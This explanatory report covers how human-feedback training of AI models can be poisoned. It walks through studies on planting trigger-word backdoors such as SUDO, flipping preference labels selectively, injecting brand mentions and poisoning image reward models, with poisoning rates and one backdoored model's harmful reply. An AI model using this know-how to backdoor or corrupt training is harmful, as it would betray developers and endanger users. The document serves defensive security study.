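# Securing AI training runs against malicious human raters and cyberattacks

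## How a training run uses human feedback, and who could attack it

A training run is the whole process that turns data, code and computing time into a finished AI model. For a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In the later stages, called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and give the sort of answers people prefer. Much of post-training depends on human judgment. People compare the model's answers, and software uses their choices to make small changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

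Securing a training run means ensuring that only the developer decides what the model learns. An attacker can submit false judgments without hacking anything, because developers pay large numbers of strangers for their judgments and train the model on them. An attacker can also break into the computers, or misuse a legitimate login, and change the data, code or weights directly. In either case, the run may finish on schedule and the model may pass its usual tests, so the developer could release it without noticing the attack.

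### From one choice to a changed model

In a single comparison, a rater (also called an annotator, labeller or evaluator) types a question to the model or receives one that someone else wrote. The rater then sees two answers and picks the better one, often on a graded scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that doesn't allow ties. Training normally keeps only which answer won, so most of the detail in these ratings is lost.

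The result is a preference pair. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) represents it as a record containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The label "chosen" records only that someone thought that answer was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

The answers usually come from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, because pairs work best when the model in training, or a closely related one, wrote them. Collection and training therefore alternate. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, a data company delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Meta collected data in 14 rounds for Llama 2. Each round gives an attacker inside this process another chance to act, but the developer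 can also check for attacks each time.

The pairs can change the model by either of two routes. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Here the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, to which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the whole practice of comparing answers in pairs. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

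P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then e² is 7.39, e¹ is 2.72, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since the chance depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

During training, the software adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual choice more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The expected label pushes the gap towards A with a strength of 0.27, while the surprising label pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.73. So a false label on a pair that the reward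 model already ranks correctly changes the model more than a true label would, and the same choice made sincerely by a rater with a minority opinion has the same effect.

Once the reward model is ready, it replaces the raters. The language model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started. A few people's choices therefore affect many answers that none of them saw.

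Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the newer route. It leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each answer it defines

reward = β × log (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The rewards of the two answers then go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before, and the loss falls when training has raised the chosen answer, relative to its starting probability, by more than the rejected one. Oddly, the probability of both answers often drops, with the rejected one dropping further, and Lambert notes that the practical effect on everything the pairs leave out is not well understood. Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B both went through DPO or a variant of it.

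*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) classes DPO as an offline method, meaning that the developer collects all the preference pairs first and then trains on a fixed file. In online RLHF, people keep giving feedback while the model learns. A fixed file is convenient for the developer, but also for an attacker who gets hold of it. Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning, and with preference pairs it takes two main forms. A label flip marks the worse answer in an existing pair as the better one, and an injection adds new, malicious examples. A developer who uses a separate reward model can test it before the language model changes, but DPO has no such intermediate stage.

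### Who supplies the judgments in 2026

Some developers employ their own raters, but large projects mostly go to contractors recruited by data companies. One of these companies, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its competitors report far larger workforces. Surge AI has recruited more than a million people, according to Fortson's *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (2025), and AI Engineer's profile of the company gives that figure as the founder's estimate. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza that beSpacific excerpts.

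These figures can't be added up to get a total. Mercor counts people working in a given week, while some figures count everyone a company has ever recruited, whether or not they are still active. Many contractors also sign up with several companies at once. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, corrected for that overlap and arrived at 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024. The workforce is large enough that no developer knows its raters personally.

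The companies also share suppliers. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 91% of its first-half 2026 revenue of $614 million came from foundation model developers, according to a Chinese summary of an article in The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

Human raters now do more than choose between two answers. Dzieza's feature, published in Chinese translation by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes contractors who write rubrics (checklists of what a good answer must contain), others who grade or apply the rubrics, and others who write model answers or look for questions the model gets wrong. Managers refer to the customer only as "the client" and give every project a code name. This secrecy makes it harder for a hostile contractor to target a particular company, but it doesn't stop one who is willing to damage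 any of them. A false rubric could also do more harm than a false label, since software may apply the same rubric to every answer the model tries.

Ordinary users also supply judgments when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Some companies train on these votes while others only use them to evaluate their models, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

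The remaining source of feedback is other AI models. A developer can have one model compare two answers from another, usually using a written list of principles, a method Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. The method is appealing because it is cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, and the cost of a label from a leading AI model at under one cent. Companies still use human data and treat it as a competitive advantage. The public does not know the proportions of human and AI feedback used in today's leading models. Replacing human raters with a model would remove the risk of malicious raters, but an attacker who altered the model's single set of instructions could bias every label at once.

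### The machinery around the data

Training on preference data requires software and hardware, and an attacker could interfere with each piece. Engineers edit the training code in a shared repository, and much of the code that matters is very short. In Lambert's textbook, the loss for a reward model takes up one line, which subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Anyone who swapped the two names would train the reward model to prefer the answers raters disliked. A developer would probably catch that change within hours, but a change that applied only to prompts on one subject would be harder to spot.

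The developer's code uses open-source packages, such as PyTorch for the arithmetic and Hugging Face's TRL for preference training, and these depend on further packages whose maintainers the developer has never met. An attack through software, data or services that the target gets from others is called a supply-chain attack.

The run takes place on a cluster, a large group of linked computers. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and anyone who can send it commands can start, stop or replace a job. Storage systems hold the datasets and the checkpoints. Checkpoints need particular care because a run restarts from the latest one after a crash, and each stage of post-training starts from a checkpoint produced by the previous stage, so tampering with one can affect all the training that follows. An attacker may have weeks to do this. Even Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fairly small open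 model from the research institute Ai2, needed a final run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training.

Some post-training uses no raters. In mathematics and programming, software checks whether an answer is right or whether the code works, and the model learns from the result. An attacker would then target that software instead of a rater.

### Who could attack, and what they could reach

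| Attacker | What they can change | What they normally cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| A single rater | Their own choices, and often the prompts they write | The model's answers, other people's labels, the code |
| Colluding raters | A larger share of the labels; also checks that rely on raters agreeing | The model's answers, the code, the cluster |
| Someone inside a breached supplier's systems | Any label, prompt or rubric before delivery, and records of who did what | The developer's code and weights, unless the systems connect |
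| An employee of the developer | Whatever their permissions cover: datasets, code, jobs, checkpoints | Changes that need a colleague's approval |
| A criminal group | Whatever a stolen password or a flawed package opens up | Systems that those credentials do not unlock |
| A state | Potentially every part of the run, through hacking, recruits or pressure on suppliers | Little, with enough time and money |

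A single rater has limited power over a training run. Rando and Tramèr point out that a rater can choose what to ask and which answer wins, but cannot write the answers or control the new ones that the model produces during reinforcement learning. In a large project, each rater also supplies only a small share of the labels. One rating project that Mercor ran for Meta had more than 5,000 people at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which quotes Business Insider. If they all did equal amounts of work, one rater would supply at most 0.02% of the labels, and fifty acting together would supply at most 1%. Papers on the subject call the share of labels that attackers supply the poisoning rate, and much of the research is about how high it has to be for an attack to work.

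An outsider who breaches a supplier could alter every rater's labels instead of one person's. Attackers breached Mercor, one such supplier, in March 2026. Employees are even better placed to interfere, as an intern at ByteDance did with the company's training jobs in 2024. Criminals mostly want money, from ransom, stolen data or free use of expensive chips. They have little obvious reason to change what a model learns, though somebody else might pay them for access. States have the motive and the patience, and can combine methods, such as planting a few raters and using an engineer to approve a harmful change.

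Most public discussion of AI security concerns theft. Stealing or exposing data, code or weights is a confidentiality attack, which leaves the developer's own model unchanged. An integrity attack changes the data, code or model, so that the developer releases something other than what it meant to build. Defences against the two kinds of attack overlap only partly. Limits on how much data can leave a building help against the theft of weights, which are very large files, but do nothing about a flipped label, because it is still a valid record of the usual size. One intrusion can also serve both purposes. A thief who copies a supplier's instructions to raters learns what its quality checks look for, and an intruder whose login can both read and write to storage can change data as easily as copy it.

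### Malice, error and honest disagreement

A wrong label does not prove that a rater is malicious. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes ordinary errors to boredom, haste, and pay per example, which rewards cutting corners. Even a rater who evades the rules, and so might resemble a saboteur in a fraud check, may not want to harm the model. One contractor in Dzieza's feature, as carried by 凤凰网, had her time for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, which data companies forbid, then used another chatbot to make the result look more human.

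Careful raters also disagree about some pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1. If each of the hundred then makes a random slip one time in ten, A's support falls to about 68 and the gap to 0.77, but A would stay ahead on average at any rate of random error below one half. If instead 24 of A's original 73 supporters switch on purpose, B wins by 51 to 49. Coordinated errors can therefore reverse a preference that random errors would only weaken. Real datasets often have one label per pair, so to get the same effect an attacker would need to push in the same direction across many similar pairs.

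However, Casper and colleagues observe that honest raters can also make mistakes in the same direction, for example when raters with a list of rules to satisfy come to favour evasive answers. Labels that lean one way are therefore not proof of malice, and a defence that looks for them will flag honest raters' shared habits as well as coordinated attacks. It may also discard the views of a real minority.

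The same survey described the problem of malicious raters early on. It argued that large-scale RLHF needs many raters, some of whom might be compromised, and noted that Anthropic had let raters talk to its models about anything they liked. A hostile rater with that freedom could reward harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase came up, making the phrase a trigger for a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears. Casper and colleagues also warned that companies looking to save money would take free data from their users, some of it poisoned. They classed poisoning by individual raters as a tractable problem, meaning one that better methods could address without giving up RLHF, and added that it was unclear how feasible such attacks were.

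## A rater who plants a secret trigger: the ETH Zurich experiment

When Casper and colleagues warned in mid-2023 that a hostile rater could plant a trigger, the attack was hypothetical. A few months later, Rando and Tramèr, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, simulated it. They wanted to plant what they call a universal jailbreak backdoor. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and finding one usually takes trial and error. With this backdoor, an attacker would only have to add one secret word to any request. In most of the experiments the word was SUDO, after the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer.

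### The attacker and the poisoned data

The hypothetical attacker is an ordinary rater who writes prompts and ranks the model's answers. The attacker asks for something harmful, ends the prompt with SUDO, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker cannot write the answers or label the new ones the model generates during reinforcement learning. However, the researchers assume that the developer reuses the raters' prompts at that stage, so some of the prompts the model trains on still end in SUDO.

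The attacker hopes that the trigger will also work on prompts that were not in the training data. The poisoned pairs cover many subjects and have little in common except SUDO, so a reward model can fit them all by learning to prefer the harmful answer whenever SUDO appears. That rule applies to any prompt, and reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for following it. To check that reinforcement learning was responsible, Rando and Tramèr trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the chosen answers. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger did not work on new prompts and topics.

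The researchers simulated the malicious rater by altering Anthropic's public harmlessness data, about 42,500 conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the less harmful of two. In each conversation, the same person both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. The researchers picked conversations at random, added SUDO to the prompt and swapped the labels. They trained Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, first by imitation, then with a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. These models are now three years old and far weaker than current ones, so the exact thresholds below are of historical interest only.

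### Why the reward model fell at 0.5% and the language model at 5%

The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
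| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or only 212 conversations, accuracy with the trigger fell from about 75% to about 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed at any poisoning rate, so a developer who ran the usual test would see nothing wrong. The lowest figures are close to a complete reversal, since a model that normally gets 73% right would score 27% if the trigger flipped all its rankings. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well. Poisoning the most harmful conversations instead of random ones made little difference.

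The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave each finished model 224 test prompts, with and without SUDO, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when they had poisoned 5% of the data, and it grew stronger at 10%. One test prompt asked whether to run over a person who stood in front of a car and wouldn't move. With SUDO added, the 13B model trained on 4% poisoned data replied, "Sorry, what was that?", while the one trained on 5% replied, "Yes! That's the only way to get them out of the way."

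Part of this tenfold gap comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. Their measure records which answer scored higher but not by how much, and at low poisoning rates the harmful answer's lead was small. That lead may be enough to rank the harmful answer first but too small to train the language model to stop refusing, particularly as training penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

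The other part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the language model writes. The model has already learned by imitation to avoid most harmful replies. To learn the backdoor, it has to write harmful replies to prompts containing SUDO often enough for the rewards to add up. At 0.5% poisoning, one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, compared with one in 20 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels in general, because honest raters disagree so often that the method has to cope with contradictory data.

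The attack worked with only 3% of the data poisoned in two variations. In the first, the language model went through the reinforcement-learning prompts twice. The effect was weaker than with 5% poisoned data and a single pass, even though the model was trained on more triggered prompts in total, so the share of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their number. In the second, every poisoned conversation was about murder. The trigger then had only a limited effect on other harmful subjects, though an attacker with one particular misuse in mind might accept that.

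The researchers thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. In a project the size of the one Mercor ran for Meta, with 5,000 raters doing equal work, reaching 5% would take about 250 raters acting together. Corrupting the reward model alone would take about 25.

The simulated attack was easier than a real one in some ways and harder in others. The researchers assumed that nobody checked the labels. They also used answers from an older model that often said harmful things, whereas a rater working with a well-behaved model might get two refusals and have nothing harmful to reward. But a real attacker could try different prompts until the model gave a harmful answer, which the researchers could not do with a fixed dataset. Searching the data for harmful requests would not help a developer detect the attack either, because the dataset exists to collect such requests.

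### Giving the prompt and the ranking to different people

In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could write the prompt and another rank the answers. They did not test this, and Anthropic hadn't tried it because a single rater per prompt had given good results. The reasoning is strong, though, because the attack needs the trigger and the false label in the same record.

Suppose attackers make up 5% of the prompt writers and 5% of the rankers, and the developer pairs the two groups at random. Only one in 20 triggered prompts then reaches a malicious ranker, so poisoned pairs make up 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the data instead of 5%. The other triggered prompts go to honest rankers, whose labels train the reward model to ignore SUDO. False labels would outnumber honest ones on triggered prompts only if attackers made up more than half of the rankers.

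The protection depends on the random pairing. If a project sends all its chemistry questions to the same few chemists, or lets people pick their own tasks, attackers can find each other's prompts. Splitting the job also takes more rater time, since a second person has to read each prompt, and it doesn't protect against an intruder who edits the records afterwards.

### Poisoning without a secret word or a false label

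An attacker who supplies finished preference pairs does not have to rely on what the model writes. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and the Technical University of Darmstadt studied this kind of injection in *Best-of-Venom*. Their attacker wants a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, and to speak well or badly of it. The attack uses no trigger, so it affects every user.

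The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite good answers to mention the name in the desired tone. They built three kinds of pairs. The first ranked the rewritten answer above a poor one, the second ranked it above an answer that mentioned the name in the opposite tone, and the third ranked a poor answer above the one with the opposite tone. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). The poisoned reward models scored the planted answers above the original good ones on average 80% to 95% of the time, and were as accurate as before on clean pairs.

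Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model with a simple method called best-of-N. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model learns to imitate it. They did this three times. The method can amplify a slight tendency quickly. If each answer has a one-in-twenty chance of mentioning Coca Cola, a batch of 32 will contain at least one mention about 81% of the time, and a poisoned reward model will tend to choose an answer that has one.

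By their criteria, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, meaning that the wanted mentions increased with training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model mentioned the name favourably in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question was. This makes for a poor attack, since any tester would notice a chatbot that brings up Coca Cola in almost every conversation. Baumgärtner and colleagues left for later work the harder task of limiting the mentions to suitable prompts.

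They found a partial defence. The language model had learned to mention the name from poisoned examples in its imitation data, and the reward model had learned to prefer those mentions from poisoned pairs. When a clean reward model scored the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked the ones that mentioned the name until they were the majority. Taking the two sets of data from different sources should therefore weaken the attack. This would not stop the ETH Zurich attack, which according to Rando and Tramèr works even when the imitation data is clean.

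Both of these attacks depend on dishonest labels. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement for models that generate images. The attacker supplies the pictures, and honest raters choose the poisoned one because it is better.

The attack exploits the difference between what a person sees in a picture and what software measures. Reward models for images usually rely on an encoder, a ready-made network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The attacker takes a good picture of, say, an old man without glasses and changes its pixels very slightly, until the encoder's numbers resemble those for a man with glasses. The attacker pairs this picture with a worse one. Raters prefer the good one, and from their choices the reward model learns to give high scores to glasses when the prompt contains the word "old". Because the trigger is an everyday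 word, ordinary users would set it off without knowing.

A 2026 revision of the paper tested six such combinations on two image models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using both reinforcement learning and DPO. With 2% of the data poisoned, the planted feature appeared in 41% to 97% of the relevant images in 22 of the 24 settings. For example, the share of "CEO" pictures that showed a bald person rose from 9% to 92% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with DPO. The two failures were both attempts to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat cartoon style, which it almost never did before the attack. Duan and colleagues think reinforcement learning therefore had almost no such images to reward, the same obstacle that protected the language models in the Zurich experiment at low poisoning rates.

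In a small check with human raters, a majority preferred the altered picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. Giving the ranking to a different person or having someone repeat it would not help against this attack. Statistical tests did little better, as the best of six detectors caught 24% of the poisoned pairs at a setting that also rejected 5% of the clean ones.

How realistic the attack is depends on where developers get their data. The revision surveys the use of RLHF in 14 image models and the ways developers obtain preference data. In the original version, the attacker publishes poisoned pairs online and waits for a developer to download them. The revised attack assumes that the attacker has access to a crowdsourced rating project and knows which encoder the developer uses. This attack would not work against a developer that generates all the pictures itself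 and hires people only to compare them.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned data. That conclusion now looks too broad, because it applies only to backdoors that must pass through a reward model to reach the language model. Attackers can plant backdoors more easily at other stages of training.

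In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the documents used in pretraining. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and a model with 4 billion parameters ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the user's request contained the trigger, an ordinary file path. The 0.1% is less alarming than it seems beside the 5% from Zurich, because it amounts to roughly 500,000 documents, while 5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data is about 2,100 conversations. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a backdoor triggered by a rare string instead of a file path worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

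Later reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove such a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) attributes this to rewards that depend only on whether the model finishes its task, since it can do so and still carry out the planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can even strengthen a planted backdoor, although the attacker has no access to that stage.

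An attacker can also succeed without raters. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked the kind of training in which software checks answers to mathematics, science and programming problems. They attached harmful requests to ordinary problems and arranged the prompts so that a model that refused would stop before giving the solution. Only a model that complied could give a correct solution, so the training rewarded compliance. About 200 such prompts, roughly 2% of the data, were enough for the attack to work. After training on mathematics, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 76% of triggered requests, up from 9% before training.

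The share of preference data that an attacker must poison has probably fallen. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the SUDO attack on two newer small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using PPO and poisoning only violent requests. With 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger produced harmful answers about 62% of the time, whereas the murder-only attack in Zurich had needed 3%. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of averaging reward scores, and their models also gave harmful answers to between a fifth and a quarter of normal prompts.

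They also used an angry tone as the trigger instead of a secret word, so a developer who searched the data for strange words would find none. After training on a selection of angry messages, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 66% of violent requests that came with an angry message it had never seen.

Even in DPO, which Dutta and colleagues found slightly easier to poison than PPO, the preferences a model learns still carry over only partly to the answers it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in DPO training, and the attack succeeded on 30% of attempts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model.

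## Choosing which labels to flip: attacks on direct preference optimization

The Zurich researchers mostly poisoned conversations at random, and choosing the most harmful ones instead made little difference. The choice matters much more under DPO. An attacker who can read the whole dataset and train a model on it can look for the pairs that would do the most damage and poison only those.

Flipping labels at random is inefficient because some pairs have little effect on the model. If both answers are polite refusals that differ by a few words, swapping the labels changes almost nothing. Random flips also partly cancel out, since one may push the model towards longer answers and the next towards shorter ones. They still have some combined effect because they all reward answers that raters disliked, but a well-chosen set pushes the model more consistently in one direction.

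### 212 chosen pairs against 1,700 random ones

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using the same data and the same kind of trigger attack as the Zurich experiment. To choose the pairs, they first trained a model with DPO on the clean data. They then ranked the pairs by the gap between the two answers' DPO rewards and poisoned those with the largest gaps, where the clean model agreed most strongly with the honest label.

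GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers to 200 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The table gives the average score for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

| Share of data poisoned | Approximate number of pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
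| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones, while 212 random pairs had no visible effect. The researchers also used a clean reward model as a second judge. It scored the harm from the 212 selected pairs at 2.46, a little below the 3.02 for the 1,700 random pairs, and the harm from the 212 random pairs at 0.08. The scores are noisy, as the drop from 3.43 to 2.93 in the random column suggests, but selected pairs did more damage than the same number of random ones at every rate from 0.5% upwards.

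A developer who stopped training after two passes through the data would have avoided most of the harm. At that point, the model with 0.5% selected poison scored 2.09, against 1.99 for random poison. The attack worked better when β, the constant in the DPO reward formula, was low, because the model could then move further from its starting point.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs that pushed the model most strongly in the average direction of training. This beat random selection but did worse than the simple ranking. Spreading the poisoned pairs evenly across different subjects did not improve the attack.

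Much of the attack's effectiveness came from the trigger. Without one, the attacker has to make the model harmful on every prompt, against the influence of all the honest labels. In that case, choosing which labels to flip only halved the amount of poison required, from 50% of the data to 25%, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical.

The best pairs to flip for one model may not be the best for another. The top-ranked pairs for Llama 2 almost never overlapped with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train therefore loses some of the advantage of choosing which pairs to flip.

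The poison was hard to filter out. Discarding the pairs that are hardest for a model to fit, a common precaution because false labels are expected to be among them, missed most of the poison. Discarding the 10% that were easiest to fit caught about 60% of the flipped pairs when the attacker had selected them, but did poorly when they were chosen at random.

### Different goals require different pairs

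In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would cost customers more because AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Their method, RankPoison, changes only labels. It takes the pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, and flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length.

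The researchers used RankPoison to flip 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset, then trained LLaMA 7B with a reward model and PPO. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. Flipping labels at random, also only in pairs where the shorter answer had won, raised the average to 74. The RankPoison model wrote a longer answer than a clean model on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for the randomly poisoned model.

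Selection also made the attack harder to notice. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison, compared with 13.7% with random flips. In a version with a trigger, the model wrote longer answers to 70% of questions that began with "How" and 54% of other questions.

RankPoison flips near-ties, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the most lopsided pairs, because the attacks have different goals. An attacker who wants a harmful model has to reverse what the model would learn from honest labels, and it would learn that most clearly from the lopsided pairs. An attacker who wants a long-winded model needs it to learn to write at length without unlearning safety. Near-ties suit that purpose, and a flipped near-tie also looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

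*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with a narrower goal, which is to make a reward model score certain target answers above or below the alternatives. A company might want to demote a competitor's product, or a propagandist might want a chatbot to leave out information about vaccines. One method flips the labels of the pairs most similar to the target. The other calculates how each label affects the target's score, which is slow for large models.

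In a safety dataset for LLaMA 7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, even after the researchers applied defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. In simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, near-complete success often required flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels. The best method varied by domain, and the simple method sometimes performed far better.

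The 0.3% rate is lower than any that worked in Zurich, but the attacker's goal was also easier. Changing the scores of a few targets takes fewer labels than teaching a model to obey any harmful request. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that the poisoned reward models significantly affected the language models trained with them.

### How the damage grows with the poisoning rate

These experiments used a handful of models, while *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in eight scenarios. In all eight, the model was trained with DPO and the trigger was an everyday phrase, "What do you think?" In four, the attacker tried to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite 3% of the chosen answers to include that term. In the other four, the attacker flipped 5% of the labels to make the model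 less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. Like RankPoison, these attacks favoured pairs of similar overall quality.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the trigger raised mentions of the planted names by an average of 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 31 in the 7B model, 78 in the 14B model and 54 in the 32B model. In the Llama 2 family, mentions rose by 67 points in the 7B model but only 12 in the 13B model. The trigger had almost no effect on the two Yi 1.5 models. Without the trigger, most models' mention rates stayed within two points of normal.

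Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target word's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in Qwen 1.5 14B, the fitted line is

log(frequency) = 153.99 × poisoning rate − 7.36

If these are natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about 4.7. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the figure is 2.6.

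The formula from Fu and colleagues suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it predicts a relative increase of only 17% in a word that appears in fewer than one answer in a thousand, and most of the growth comes at higher rates. The formula also fits the results only roughly. At 5% it predicts that an impossible 140% of answers will mention Tesla, and at 3% it predicts about 6%, whereas the main experiment at that rate produced a rise of 65 points. The formula supports the view that damage accelerates as poison accumulates, but it can't forecast the damage precisely.

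The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 97 points when it was SUDO. Strange triggers work better, but a developer can find them more easily.

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned examples. In one test, the researchers put "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" in the poisoned prompts and earlier years in the clean ones. Llama 3's helpfulness score fell from 63 to 27 for the poisoned years, and it stayed low for 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training, so a developer who found and blocked the two original triggers would still have a backdoored model.

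### What a single flip does

These experiments show that selection helps, but not how few flips could be enough. Yang and colleagues worked out the minimum number for a simplified kind of model called log-linear. A fixed encoder turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, or features, written ψ. Training adjusts only the weights θ, one per feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(ψ·θ), where ψ·θ is the sum of each feature times its weight.

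Each preference pair contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that tells the training software how to change each weight. Let Δψ be the features of the honestly chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the honest choice. Then

gradient with the honest label = −β × (1 − p) × Δψ

gradient with the flipped label = β × p × Δψ

difference = β × Δψ

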